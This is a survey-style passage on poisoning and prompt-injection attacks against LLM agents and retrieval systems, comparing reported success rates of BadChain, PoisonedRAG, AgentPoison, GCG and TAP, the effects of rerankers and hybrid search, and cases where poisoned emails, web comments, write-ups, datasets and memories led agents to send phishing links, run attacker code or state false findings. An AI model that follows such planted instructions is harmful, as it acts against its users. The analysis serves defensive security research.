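Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, ran BadChain, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison on the same agents, with models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The averages below are computed from their results for five closed and five open-weight models. An attack counts as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted: destructive operations such as deleting a database on the coding task, incorrect answers on question answering, and unsafe control such as a sudden stop on driving.

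| Task and models | BadChain | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, closed | 43% | 78% | 85% |
| Coding, open | 18% | 36% | 56% |
| Question answering, closed | 23% | 84% | 44% |
| Question answering, open | 15% | 35% | 51% |
| Driving, closed | 44% | 69% | 72% |
| Driving, open | 95% | 38% | 57% |

BadChain beat AgentPoison on driving with every open model, and its success rate there was never below 92%. Feng and colleagues classify BadChain as an attack on the agent's planning and insert it at that stage, so it did not depend on retrieval. This fits the weak-trigger explanation, since BadChain had trailed AgentPoison on a driving agent when retrieval was required.

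Retrieval can't explain all of BadChain's failures in an agent. BadChain did not have to get past retrieval on coding or question answering either, and it still did worse than AgentPoison. Its malicious step was designed for worked problems that lead to a single answer, and may suit some agent tasks better than others.

It is also unclear how well the evaluation tested whether the memory attacks could get poisoned records retrieved. The framework lets an attack change what the memory component returns, whereas a real attacker would have to plant a record that ranks highly enough to be retrieved. The results for PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison may therefore mainly measure how the model responds to poisoned text.

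Feng and colleagues also averaged attack success rates by the part of the agent targeted. For the GPT models, attacks on memory succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 60% for tools and 44% for planning. For the Claude models, the figures were 55%, 23% and 10%. The abstract calls the GPT figures "trigger persistence", but the results section presents the same numbers as average success rates, so they don't measure how long a trigger's influence lasts.

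They conclude that the part of the agent under attack matters more than the task. Memory attacks had the highest average success rate for most model families, though not for DeepSeek. But BadChain's success rate on open models ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the task, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. On web shopping, it succeeded 97% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never with GPT-4o mini, while on coding it succeeded 1% of the time with Claude and 61% with GPT-4o mini. A ranking of methods based on one model and one task may therefore not hold for others.

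### Automated injection without a retrieval barrier

GCG scored low in the AgentPoison comparison, but it might do well if the model could read its text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) comes close to testing this. The paper adapts GCG to indirect prompt injection and places the text in emails, files and other content that the agent reads during its task. It also adapts TAP, a jailbreak method in which one language model writes attacks and revises them based on the target's responses. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging environments, with 80 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's task.

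| Target model | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | below 1% | 4.7% |

The figures are for attacks meant to work across many tasks. For GPT-5, whose weights are not public, Hofer and colleagues reused the GCG text they had produced on open models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. Software checked this by inspecting the environment afterwards. Agents rarely take such actions by accident, so the rate of false successes should be close to zero.

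GCG succeeded only about a quarter of the time against a small open model, even when its text did not have to rank highly in a search, so retrieval explains only part of its weakness in agents. Getting a model to start an answer it would otherwise refuse is a different task from getting it to call the right tool with the right details. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, also makes this distinction. It found that GCG, which uses the model's weights, did worse against the best defences than an attack that did not need them.

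GCG's text also transferred badly between companies' models. Hofer and colleagues tested attacks that had worked on Qwen3 4B against seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AgentPoison's triggers appear to transfer better between embedding models, perhaps because they only have to give a request an unusual meaning, whereas GCG's text has to produce a particular response.

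The low average for GPT-5 understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Hofer and colleagues made four independent attempts at each attack, and TAP's best version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairings.

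## When ordinary retrieval keeps injected text out, and when it does not

In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, the agent was certain to read the injected text. Most text in a large store reaches the prompt only if it is retrieved, and Chang and colleagues measured how often a single planted item was. A plain injected instruction never reached the top five results. Text optimised for retrieval reached the top five for 94% of questions on average, but the attacker knew each question in advance and could submit text to the embedding model.

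Ordinary ranking therefore stops attackers who plant text without targeting likely queries, but it protects much less against those who can predict what people will ask. Keyword search and rerankers also help, mainly against attacks whose designers did not expect them.

### One planted item in 11 collections

Chang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 11 public benchmarks for search engines, planted one item per question, and checked whether the search returned it among the first five results. Every item carried the same instruction for the model to give a fixed answer whatever the question.

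The attacker in this test only needs to send text to the embedding model and read the embeddings it returns, and cannot read the model's weights or the collection. If the system uses a commercial embedding service, anyone can pay for that access.

The instruction alone never reached the top five results in any collection. Zero successes in 1,100 tries suggests a true rate below about 0.3%, at least for this instruction. The table shows the results when the researchers added text optimised for retrieval. It gives the standard sizes for the three smallest collections because the sizes Chang and colleagues print are ten times too large.

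| Collection | Subject | Documents | Optimised item in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web search | 8.8 million | 74.0% |
| ArguAna | Counterarguments | 8,700 | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID | Covid research | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| FiQA | Finance | 58,000 | 97.8% |
| Natural Questions | General knowledge | 2.7 million | 98.6% |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step questions | 5.2 million | 100% |
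| DBPedia | People, places and things | 4.6 million | 100% |
| SCIDOCS | Scientific citations | 26,000 | 100% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 5,200 | 100% |
| NFCorpus | Nutrition and medicine | 3,600 | 100% |

The abstract describes retrieval as "near-100%", which is fair for eight of the 11 benchmarks. The MS MARCO result also varied between runs of the attack, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. When Chang and colleagues allowed more optimised text, retrieval rates on MS MARCO and ArguAna typically rose above 80%.

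### Off-topic instructions and on-topic falsehoods

The injected instruction was unrelated to the questions, which made it much easier to keep out than the on-topic falsehoods used in knowledge poisoning. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues planted one false passage per question without optimising it. That passage ranked in the top five search results for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA.

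On HotpotQA, the unoptimised passages also led Llama 2 7B to give the false answer 66% of the time, as often as the best optimised ones. The finding that unoptimised text is never retrieved therefore applies to off-topic instructions and provides little evidence about knowledge poisoning.

Adding harmless text to an injected instruction helps it get retrieved only if the text is relevant to the question. Chang and colleagues tested an earlier method that padded malicious emails with general descriptions of companies, and its retrieval rate was effectively zero.

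### Competition from genuine documents

To be retrieved, a planted item must score higher than the *K*th-best genuine document, whose score Chang and colleagues call the corpus competition level. On MS MARCO, the fifth-ranked genuine document's similarity to the question was 0.82 where the attack failed and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, it averaged only about 0.64, and the attack never failed.

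A store with many documents on a question's subject should therefore resist planted passages better than one with a single good match. The comparison shows only a correlation, but the experiment by Zhang, Xin and colleagues supports this conclusion, because adding true passages to a store pushed many planted ones out of the top five.

Competition may not explain every failure. ArguAna's requests are whole arguments averaging 193 words, while the averages in the other ten collections are between 3 and 18. A short piece of optimised text may be unable to match such a long request, whatever else is in the store.

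The number of documents matters less than their subjects. The attack failed almost as often on ArguAna, which has fewer than 9,000 documents, as on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million, but it nearly always succeeded on three collections of around 5 million. Chang and colleagues found no visible relationship between a collection's size and the attack's success.

A larger store does make injected text somewhat less likely to be retrieved when everything else stays similar. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured this with a knowledge poisoning attack that plants one fluent, optimised passage per question. As a Wikipedia-based store grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of questions with the planted passage in the top ten results fell from 86.4% to 74.2%.

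The share of answers that endorsed the false claim fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%. Qian suggests that genuine passages in the prompt diluted the planted one's effect even when the search returned it.

### Newer and unfamiliar embedding models

Chang and colleagues also ran their attack on eight embedding models, from small open ones to commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. They report near-perfect retrieval on all of them and conclude that stronger models are no safer, although they later give a rate of about 80% for OpenAI's model.

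This makes sense, because developers train and select embedding models to find genuine documents, and the usual tests of search quality contain no text written to fool the model. But the comparison used only FiQA, where the default model already let through 97.8% of planted items. A harder collection such as MS MARCO might have revealed differences between models.

The attack's success depended more on whether the attacker knew which model the system used. Text optimised on one of Alibaba's Qwen models usually worked on the others, but text optimised on the smallest Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Text optimised on OpenAI's model reached the top five 74% of the time on average across the eight models, and more than 60% of the time on every model except Contriever, an older open model. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs at least a good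 guess about the target's model to succeed.

Qian found that passages transferred more evenly between retrieval models. Passages optimised on Contriever reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions on that model and for 57% to 73% on five others, including commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere.

### One known question or many unknown ones

The earlier paper *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave the attacker a different goal, which was to get a handful of passages retrieved for as many questions as possible, including questions the attacker had never seen. The attacker had full access to the embedding model and used a method called HotFlip, which produced gibberish. An attack counted as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results, a looser standard than the top five.

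*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) reran the original code. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions.

| Embedding model | One passage: original | One passage: rerun | 50 passages: original | 50 passages: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
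| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

Most results held up, but the jump from 0.5% to 48.4% did not. Li and colleagues suspect it comes from a typing error in the original paper.

They also report that the attack weakens against more advanced and recent models. The way each system scores similarity explains this better than age does, since DPR dates from 2020 and resisted best, while Contriever came out a year later and did worst. These experiments used the dot product, which is the cosine formula without the division by the arrows' lengths. For the request (3, 4) in the first section's example, the items (4, 3) and (8, 6) both have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their dot products are 24 and 48, so the second item ranks higher only because its arrow is longer.

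Li and colleagues found that planted passages benefited from having long embedding vectors on Contriever, where their vectors were about five times as long as those of normal passages. On Dragon+, a newer model, they were only 8% longer. In a test where the attacker knew some of the documents but none of the questions, planted passages making up 0.01% of the store reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions on Contriever, but had little effect on Dragon+ or DPR. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of a long vector, although neither study tested it as a remedy.

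These studies and Chang and colleagues, who found newer models just as vulnerable, can both be right, because a model can resist passages meant for many questions well and those meant for one known question hardly at all. A passage meant for many questions has to be close to all of them at once, which is impossible if the model places different questions far apart. A passage meant for one known question only has to be close to that question, and such a position always exists because the question itself occupies it.

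The results on transfer also differ. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they moved passages between similar models and no success across model families, and Li and colleagues also measured 0% in most combinations. The results probably differ because gibberish exploits the quirks of one model, whereas text that is recognisably about the question's subject should score fairly well on any competent model. Qian's passages were fluent and on topic, and an example in Chang and colleagues' paper also contains words about its question's subject. The older results therefore should not reassure anyone who relies on keeping an embedding model secret.

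### Keyword, semantic and hybrid search

Many systems use keyword search alongside or instead of embeddings. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Zhong and colleagues tested BM25 on their 50 gibberish passages, which the embedding model had placed close to the questions. None reached the top 20 for any question.

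An attacker who knows the question can easily get past keyword search. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per question, each containing the question and an injected instruction. They compared the keyword method BM25, an older semantic method called latent semantic analysis, and a hybrid that merges the two rankings. The table shows how often the top ten results contained a planted document, and how often they contained a relevant genuine one before and after the attack.

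| Search method | SciFact: planted | SciFact: genuine, before and after | NFCorpus: planted | NFCorpus: genuine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 100% | 80%, 74% | 88% | 68%, 62% |
| Semantic | 100% | 45%, 37% | 82% | 56%, 50% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 66%, 55% | 91% | 62%, 55% |

The hybrid let in at least as many planted documents as either method alone. A document that repeats the question ranks high in both methods, so merging their rankings gives no protection. BGE-small, a modern embedding model, did no better, ranking planted documents in the top ten for 100% of questions on SciFact and 99% on NFCorpus.

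Most questions that had a relevant genuine document in the top ten still had one after the planted text was added, so a model would often have received true text alongside the planted text. Sung and colleagues did not test how a model would respond to the mixture. Their two collections are also the two smallest of the 11 in the table, and Chang and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on both.

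*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports more favourable results for hybrid search. The attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the top five results from a store of 67,941 computer security forum posts. This happened in 19 of 50 attempts with embeddings alone and in none with a hybrid of embeddings and BM25. The planted documents were optimised for the embedding model, so there was no particular reason for them to share words with the request. When Thornton optimised for both methods at once, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded, but this test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the planted documents had less competition.

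Thornton's abstract also reports 0% attack success on FEVER, but the retriever returned both planted documents in all 25 attacks, with or without hybrid search. The attacks counted as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice.

### Chunking and reranking

Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against rerankers, which they acknowledge might weaken it. Unlike an embedding model, which processes the request and the document separately, a reranker processes them together, so it can give a low score to a document that repeats the question without answering it. Reranking takes longer, so systems usually apply it only to a shortlist.

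In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues planted five documents per question in the Natural Questions store. The search returned 100 candidates, and one of two small rerankers, trained only on ordinary data, chose five of them. The attack success rates in the table show how often Llama 3 8B then gave the attacker's answer, so they reflect both retrieval and the model's response.

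| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| False text not tuned for retrieval | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
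| New attack, with access | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

Reranking nearly eliminated the injected instructions but did little against plain false text, which looks like an answer to the question. It mostly removed the advantage the other attacks had gained by tuning their text for the first search.

Yang and colleagues call this protection a "free lunch", since many systems already have a reranker. But they describe adding the question to every candidate before reranking, so that planted documents containing the question no longer stood out. Ordinary systems don't do this, so their rerankers may protect them less.

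The new attack, which uses text written in anticipation of a reranker, succeeded about twice as often as PoisonedRAG, even though the attacker had no access to the reranker.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, also found that three earlier attacks succeeded less often against systems that split documents into chunks and rerank them. The attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time without these steps and 12% to 37% with them. Splitting can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that carries the false claim. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for systems that use both steps still succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Their main results do not separate the effect of chunking from that of reranking.

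Qian found a smaller effect, perhaps because the planted passages already read naturally. The share of questions with a planted passage in the top ten fell from 84.6% with embeddings alone to 79.2% with hybrid search, 73.2% with a reranker and 67.3% with both. Larger rerankers lowered the share to about 68% without hybrid search. An adaptive attack that used a reranker from the same family as the defender's reversed about half of the reranker's reduction, bringing the share back up to 79.4%.

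Sung and colleagues tried a reranker that promotes variety by penalising results for resembling each other. Planted documents still reached the top ten exactly as often as before, presumably because such a method can push down near-copies and still keep one of them.

### An email agent with predictable questions

Chang and colleagues also traced the effect of planted text through to an agent's actions. They used real emails from the energy company Enron and generated ten questions that one employee might often ask about work. For each question, they planted one email, then asked an agent to answer or to write a message using the mailbox.

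The agents often rewrote the question before searching, sometimes heavily, so the attacker no longer knew the exact wording of the search. For one task with GPT-4o, this cut the retrieval rate of emails that only repeated the question to 56%. The optimised emails still reached the top five in 98% to 100% of runs. The table shows what the agents did with the emails that combined optimised text with the question.

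| Harmful result | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the attacker's fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Sends an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Copies the injected instructions into that email | 18% | 64% |
| Emails every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Runs the attacker's code, single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Runs the attacker's code, team of agents | 80% | 36% |

When retrieval was near-perfect, the chance of harm ranged from near zero to near certainty. GPT-4o rarely ran the code when working alone but did so in 80% of runs as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from a teammate, and never saw the email that led to it. Each figure comes from only ten questions with five runs each, and both models date from 2024.

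The test assumes that an outsider can guess what an employee will ask, though the guess need not be exact. For longer SciFact requests, Sung and colleagues planted documents containing a random fifth of the request's useful words, and hybrid search ranked one in the top ten 39.5% of the time. With two fifths of the words, the rate was 89.5%. An attacker with no idea of the question does far worse, and PoisonedRAG's passages hardly ever appeared for questions they did not target. AgentPoison does not require the attacker to guess the question, but it assumes that the request contains the trigger.

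Relevance ranking therefore works as an accidental filter when requests are hard to predict and several genuine documents answer each one. A customer help desk may meet neither condition, since people ask the same questions every day and often only one article answers them. Operators could find weak spots without a purpose-built defence by checking which common questions have a low-scoring fifth result. A high score would not make a question safe, though, because optimised text still reached the top five for 74% of MS MARCO questions.

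## Research and security agents that read poisoned sources

Three studies from 2026 found that agents that do their own research are not hard to target, even though they write many searches that no attacker sees in advance. The studies covered agents that write reports from the web, look for security flaws and analyse scientific data. The planted material made false claims but gave no commands. The agents rejected it mostly when they had something to check it against, and even then they often didn't check.

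### Why the same web pages keep turning up

A deep-research agent breaks a question into parts, runs a series of web searches and writes a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran three such open-source agents on 176 questions in 11 groups, each on one topic, such as how to cancel an internet contract.

User-written pages, on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions, and one agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions comparing two products.

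This is probably because the agents' searches vary much more in wording than in subject, and a search engine can return only so many popular discussions of an everyday problem. Someone who can comment on one of those pages may therefore have their comment retrieved for many questions without predicting any of them. Pages recurred most for topics where people rely on each other's advice. They hardly recurred for weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health sites dominate those results.

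### Exposure, citation and mention

Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added a sentence promoting an invented product or service, without altering any live web page. For each agent and topic, they targeted the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often.

They then measured how often each agent received the altered text (exposure), cited the altered page in its report (citation), and named the invented product in the report (mention). All three agents used GPT-4o mini.

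| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but those figures are the mention rates among exposed runs only. Among all reports, 22–37% named the product. Background error is not a concern because an agent is very unlikely to invent the same product by itself, and no report named one without exposure.

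Zhang and colleagues call exposure, or whether the altered text reaches the model, the bottleneck. This holds for citations in Co-STORM, which copies every search snippet into its notes and so cited the altered page every time. It holds less well for mentions, because in all three agents the text was more likely to reach the model than to produce a mention once it had.

When the agents read whole discussion threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of exposed runs mentioned the made-up product. In PoisonedRAG, the attack succeeded much less often when the share of planted passages was smaller. The results may differ because true passages contradicted PoisonedRAG's false answers, whereas there was no other writing about the made-up product to contradict the planted text.

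A further test used a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements. The agent found the planted text less often, in 21.5% of runs, but it still named the invented compound in 46.5% of those runs, or 10% of all runs. The added variety hardly changed how the agent treated the planted text once it found it. The paper calls these mentions recommendations, which is a little strong, because in one printed example the agent reported only that some users had switched to the compound.

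The researchers could not test commercial agents without publishing false text on the real web, so they counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although an agent can read pages it does not cite.

Companies are already planting such text. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a Reddit biohacking forum banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement because sellers were using the forum to influence chatbots.

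Blocking user-written sites would stop this attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Co-STORM, the average quality score of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because the score may not reflect the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for restaurant tips, but their measurements don't show it.

### A security agent with 8,651 write-ups

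*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied an agent that looks for security flaws and consults a store of 8,651 write-ups explaining how people found and exploited flaws. The tasks were 11 hacking exercises and 11 real vulnerabilities from public lists. Each planted write-up contained a false technical claim meant to make the agent dismiss a real flaw or pursue a dead end.

The poison adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's strategy depends on a claim found only in the planted write-up. It does not count cases in which the agent only repeats the claim, and it does not measure damage.

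In one set of tests, the researchers gave the agent the planted write-up along with the exercise files to measure whether it would follow the text once it had it. Some claims were adopted and others rejected. But when the planted write-up was the only relevant source, every model adopted it in every exercise tested (five for Claude, nine each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro).

In another set of tests, the agent had to find the write-up by searching a copy of the store. The planted write-up ranked at or near the top whenever the attack succeeded, and when the attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. Park and colleagues report these tests mainly through examples and give no overall adoption rate. Where necessary, they removed correct write-ups so that the planted one had no rivals. Competition from genuine documents often keeps planted text out of search results,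 so these tests are weak evidence of how often a search of the full store would return the planted write-up.

### When the security agent rejected a false claim

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent could use to refute each claim:

- If the code in front of the agent contradicted the claim, the agent rejected it once it had looked.
- If the code didn't settle the matter, the outcome depended on what the model had learned in training.
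- If the claim concerned how some outside software behaves when it runs, and the model didn't know, the agent adopted it.

The second case is where newer models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted, but both adopted others.

The results for real vulnerabilities split the same way. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim for all three well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a famous 2021 flaw. It adopted the false claim for seven of the eight disclosed after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the database software Redis. Opus 4.6 rejected that claim by citing details of how Redis works, whereas an earlier model had adopted it.

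The model had also learned about the well-documented vulnerabilities in training, so the test cannot separate the protective effect of many good, independent sources in the store from that of the model's knowledge from training. Park and colleagues report that retrieving several sources substantially reduced adoption when correct ones were available, but they give no figure.

The explanation is also somewhat circular, because the researchers assigned claims to the three groups partly according to whether agents adopted them. In the search test, the agent rejected one exercise's false claim after finding code that contradicted it, but a later test lists the same exercise among those whose claims the code cannot settle, with 100% adoption.

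"Cannot check" may also overstate the agents' limits, since none of them tried to find out which software version was installed or to run a test. When the researchers told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not, adoption fell from 100% to about zero on five exercises. The instruction added no evidence, but it made the agent rely on the source code it already had.

### Poisoned datasets in automated science

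A dataset is harder to judge than a write-up, because a false number looks like any other number. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether altered data could lead research agents to false findings on five topics, including hiring discrimination, traffic stops and the safety of self-driving cars.

For each topic, they altered a copy of a public dataset, wrote misleading documentation for it and uploaded it to a data-sharing site where only their test agents could see it. One version contradicted the original findings and another exaggerated them. A different team member wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset.

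The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received every request in three wordings, ranging from one neutral sentence to a long prompt calling for critical analysis. With two false versions per topic and five repeats, there were 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the planted data in 84% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.6%, with false results entering the analysis without any caveat or sign of detection. The scoring rule counts either false statistics or false conclusions as a success, so the share of reports that reached a false conclusion may be lower. Contradicting the original finding worked about as well as exaggerating it.

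Full success was most common with Gemini, at 62%, followed by Claude at 55% and Codex at 31%. The agents flagged the data as faulty or manipulated in only 6% of all runs, and when they did, they usually blamed honest error.

Instructing the agents to start with a search tool that covered the planted data may have raised the download rate, although the tool also returned many genuine datasets.

### Less use, but no more detection

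Asking for critical analysis helped a great deal, though not because the agents noticed the manipulation. The third row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | Neutral request | Critical request |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the planted data | 90.7% | 76.7% |
| Reached a false conclusion from it | 61.3% | 26.7% |
| False conclusion, if downloaded | 68% | 35% |
| Flagged the data | 3.3% | 6.0% |

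Gyevnár and colleagues found no reliable effect of the request on detection. They conclude that in many cases the attack failed because agents didn't find the data or didn't use it. Some searches were too broad or too narrow to find it. In other runs, the agent set the data aside because it wasn't peer-reviewed or didn't suit the requested method.

They emphasise that prompts change which dataset an agent retrieves, but the table suggests that this explains the smaller part of the fall in false conclusions. If 68% of downloads had still led to a false conclusion, the lower download rate would have reduced false conclusions only to about 52%. Most of the fall to 26.7% therefore came after the download, when agents left the data out of their conclusions without recognising what was wrong with it. This protection is fragile because it would not stop an attacker whose data happened to suit the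 method.

Even agents with both the genuine and planted versions of the data sometimes doubted the genuine one, repeating criticisms from the planted documentation. One agent described the planted dataset as pre-registered, meaning its creators had published their research plan in advance, although the documentation contained no such claim.

### Do stronger models check sources better?

The three studies can't settle this. Zhang and colleagues used a single small model, and Gyevnár and colleagues compared products from different companies rather than weaker and stronger models. *Poisoned Playbooks* does show progress between two generations of Claude, but this was partly due to the newer model's greater knowledge, which doesn't help with newly announced vulnerabilities.

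In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three models in each of two open-source research agents. A single misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from zero to 54.7% on average. With three misleading documents, the weakest model did worst in one agent and the strongest did worst in the other.

The models could recognise the falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three they later tested, all judged it misleading. Those three models then endorsed many of the false conclusions in their own reports. A model that can identify a falsehood when asked may still not check for one during a long task.

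Agents give some weight to where a claim appears to come from, though Zhang said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Zhu and colleagues found that agents endorsed the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the document looked like a research paper and in 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. With Gemini Deep Research, the rate was 54% for documents attributed to prestigious institutions and 8% for those attributed to obscure ones. An attacker can choose how a document looks and which institution it names, so an agent that relies on these features is trusting the attacker's description of the source.

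### Is independent evidence the main protection?

Independent evidence can help only if the agent uses it. The clearest test is *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks in a closed collection of documents. Two separate sets of records lead to each correct answer, although no single record states it. The researchers ran every task with and without one added summary that looks ordinary but states a wrong answer.

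Four models solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the summary. With it, they solved 1% to 26%, even though all the true records were still there. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the second-best score without the summary, was one of the two models that fell to 1%.

GPT-5.4 usually stopped searching before it had collected enough evidence. It retrieved at least one true record in every run, but it averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and found a complete set of records in only 16 runs, down from 45. It could weigh the evidence when the researchers gave it all the records at once, answering 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the false summary.

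This design favors the false answer, because an agent can find it in one document but needs several to find the true one. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer raised accuracy from 12% to 63%. Independent evidence therefore protects an agent much better when it is as easy to find and read as the falsehood. A false write-up about a new vulnerability has an advantage because the full explanation may not exist yet.

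The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a report's claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. An agent can pass a citation check by accurately quoting a page that an attacker planted.

Telling agents to be careful helped less than telling them what to check. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%, while an instruction that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67%. Gyevnár and colleagues found that asking agents to act as rigorous scientists left the attack's full success rate at 16.7%, but an audit that included comparing each dataset with related ones reduced it to zero. In both studies, the people who wrote the more specific instructions knew what kind of falsehood the agent would meet.

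## Poisoning an agent's long-term memory

In these studies, a false source misled the research agents for the duration of one report. An agent with long-term memory may save what it read and use it in later sessions, when the source is no longer in the prompt. Memory poisoning exploits this by getting the agent itself to save the harmful content.

In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents often saved planted text, in some cases nearly every time. How often the attack changed their later behaviour ranged from never to nearly always, depending on the memory system, the model, the agent's older memories and whether the later request was on a related subject.

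### Four ways an agent writes memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four channels through which agents write long-term memory.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself |
| Standing policy | Any content that arrives during a task | The model's judgement of what the developer's instructions tell it to keep |
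| Compressing a conversation | The conversation ends or gets too long | The model's summary |
| Turning experience into a procedure | A finished task, a corrected error or a new way of working | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

The first channel is meant for the user, but a model can mistake an instruction on a web page for the user's own. The other three need no instruction. An agent may save a false statement about company policy because it looks useful, or keep a false claim in a summary because it appears in several documents.

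Saved procedures pose the most risk because the agent carries out their steps. Some agents also revise a procedure each time they use it. Dash and colleagues argue that these revisions could entrench a harmful step, because the agent treats any step that ran without an error as sound. They did not test this over repeated uses.

### Why one write can be enough

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely reports a colleague's new address. The assistant saves the address while it processes the inbox. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Deleting the original email would not help, because the assistant uses the saved address.

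The saved version may also not record where it came from. An email from a stranger can become a note about the user's contacts, with nothing in a later session to mark it as less trustworthy than something the user typed. Dash and colleagues found no robust way of tracking where memories came from in current systems.

Even a small risk per session adds up. If a memory causes harm in a share *p* of later sessions, independently each time, the chance of harm in at least one of *n* sessions is

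$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 10%, the probability over 20 sessions is 88%. Real risks vary more, because a memory may affect every request of one kind and none of another.

### MPBench and the two agents

Dash and colleagues also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. Each case plants harmful text in something the agent handles during a task, such as a file or an email. After the session, a language model judges whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction. The benchmark then sends the agent a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response reflects that instruction.

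The tests used two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "influence" is the share of successful writes that affected the new session.

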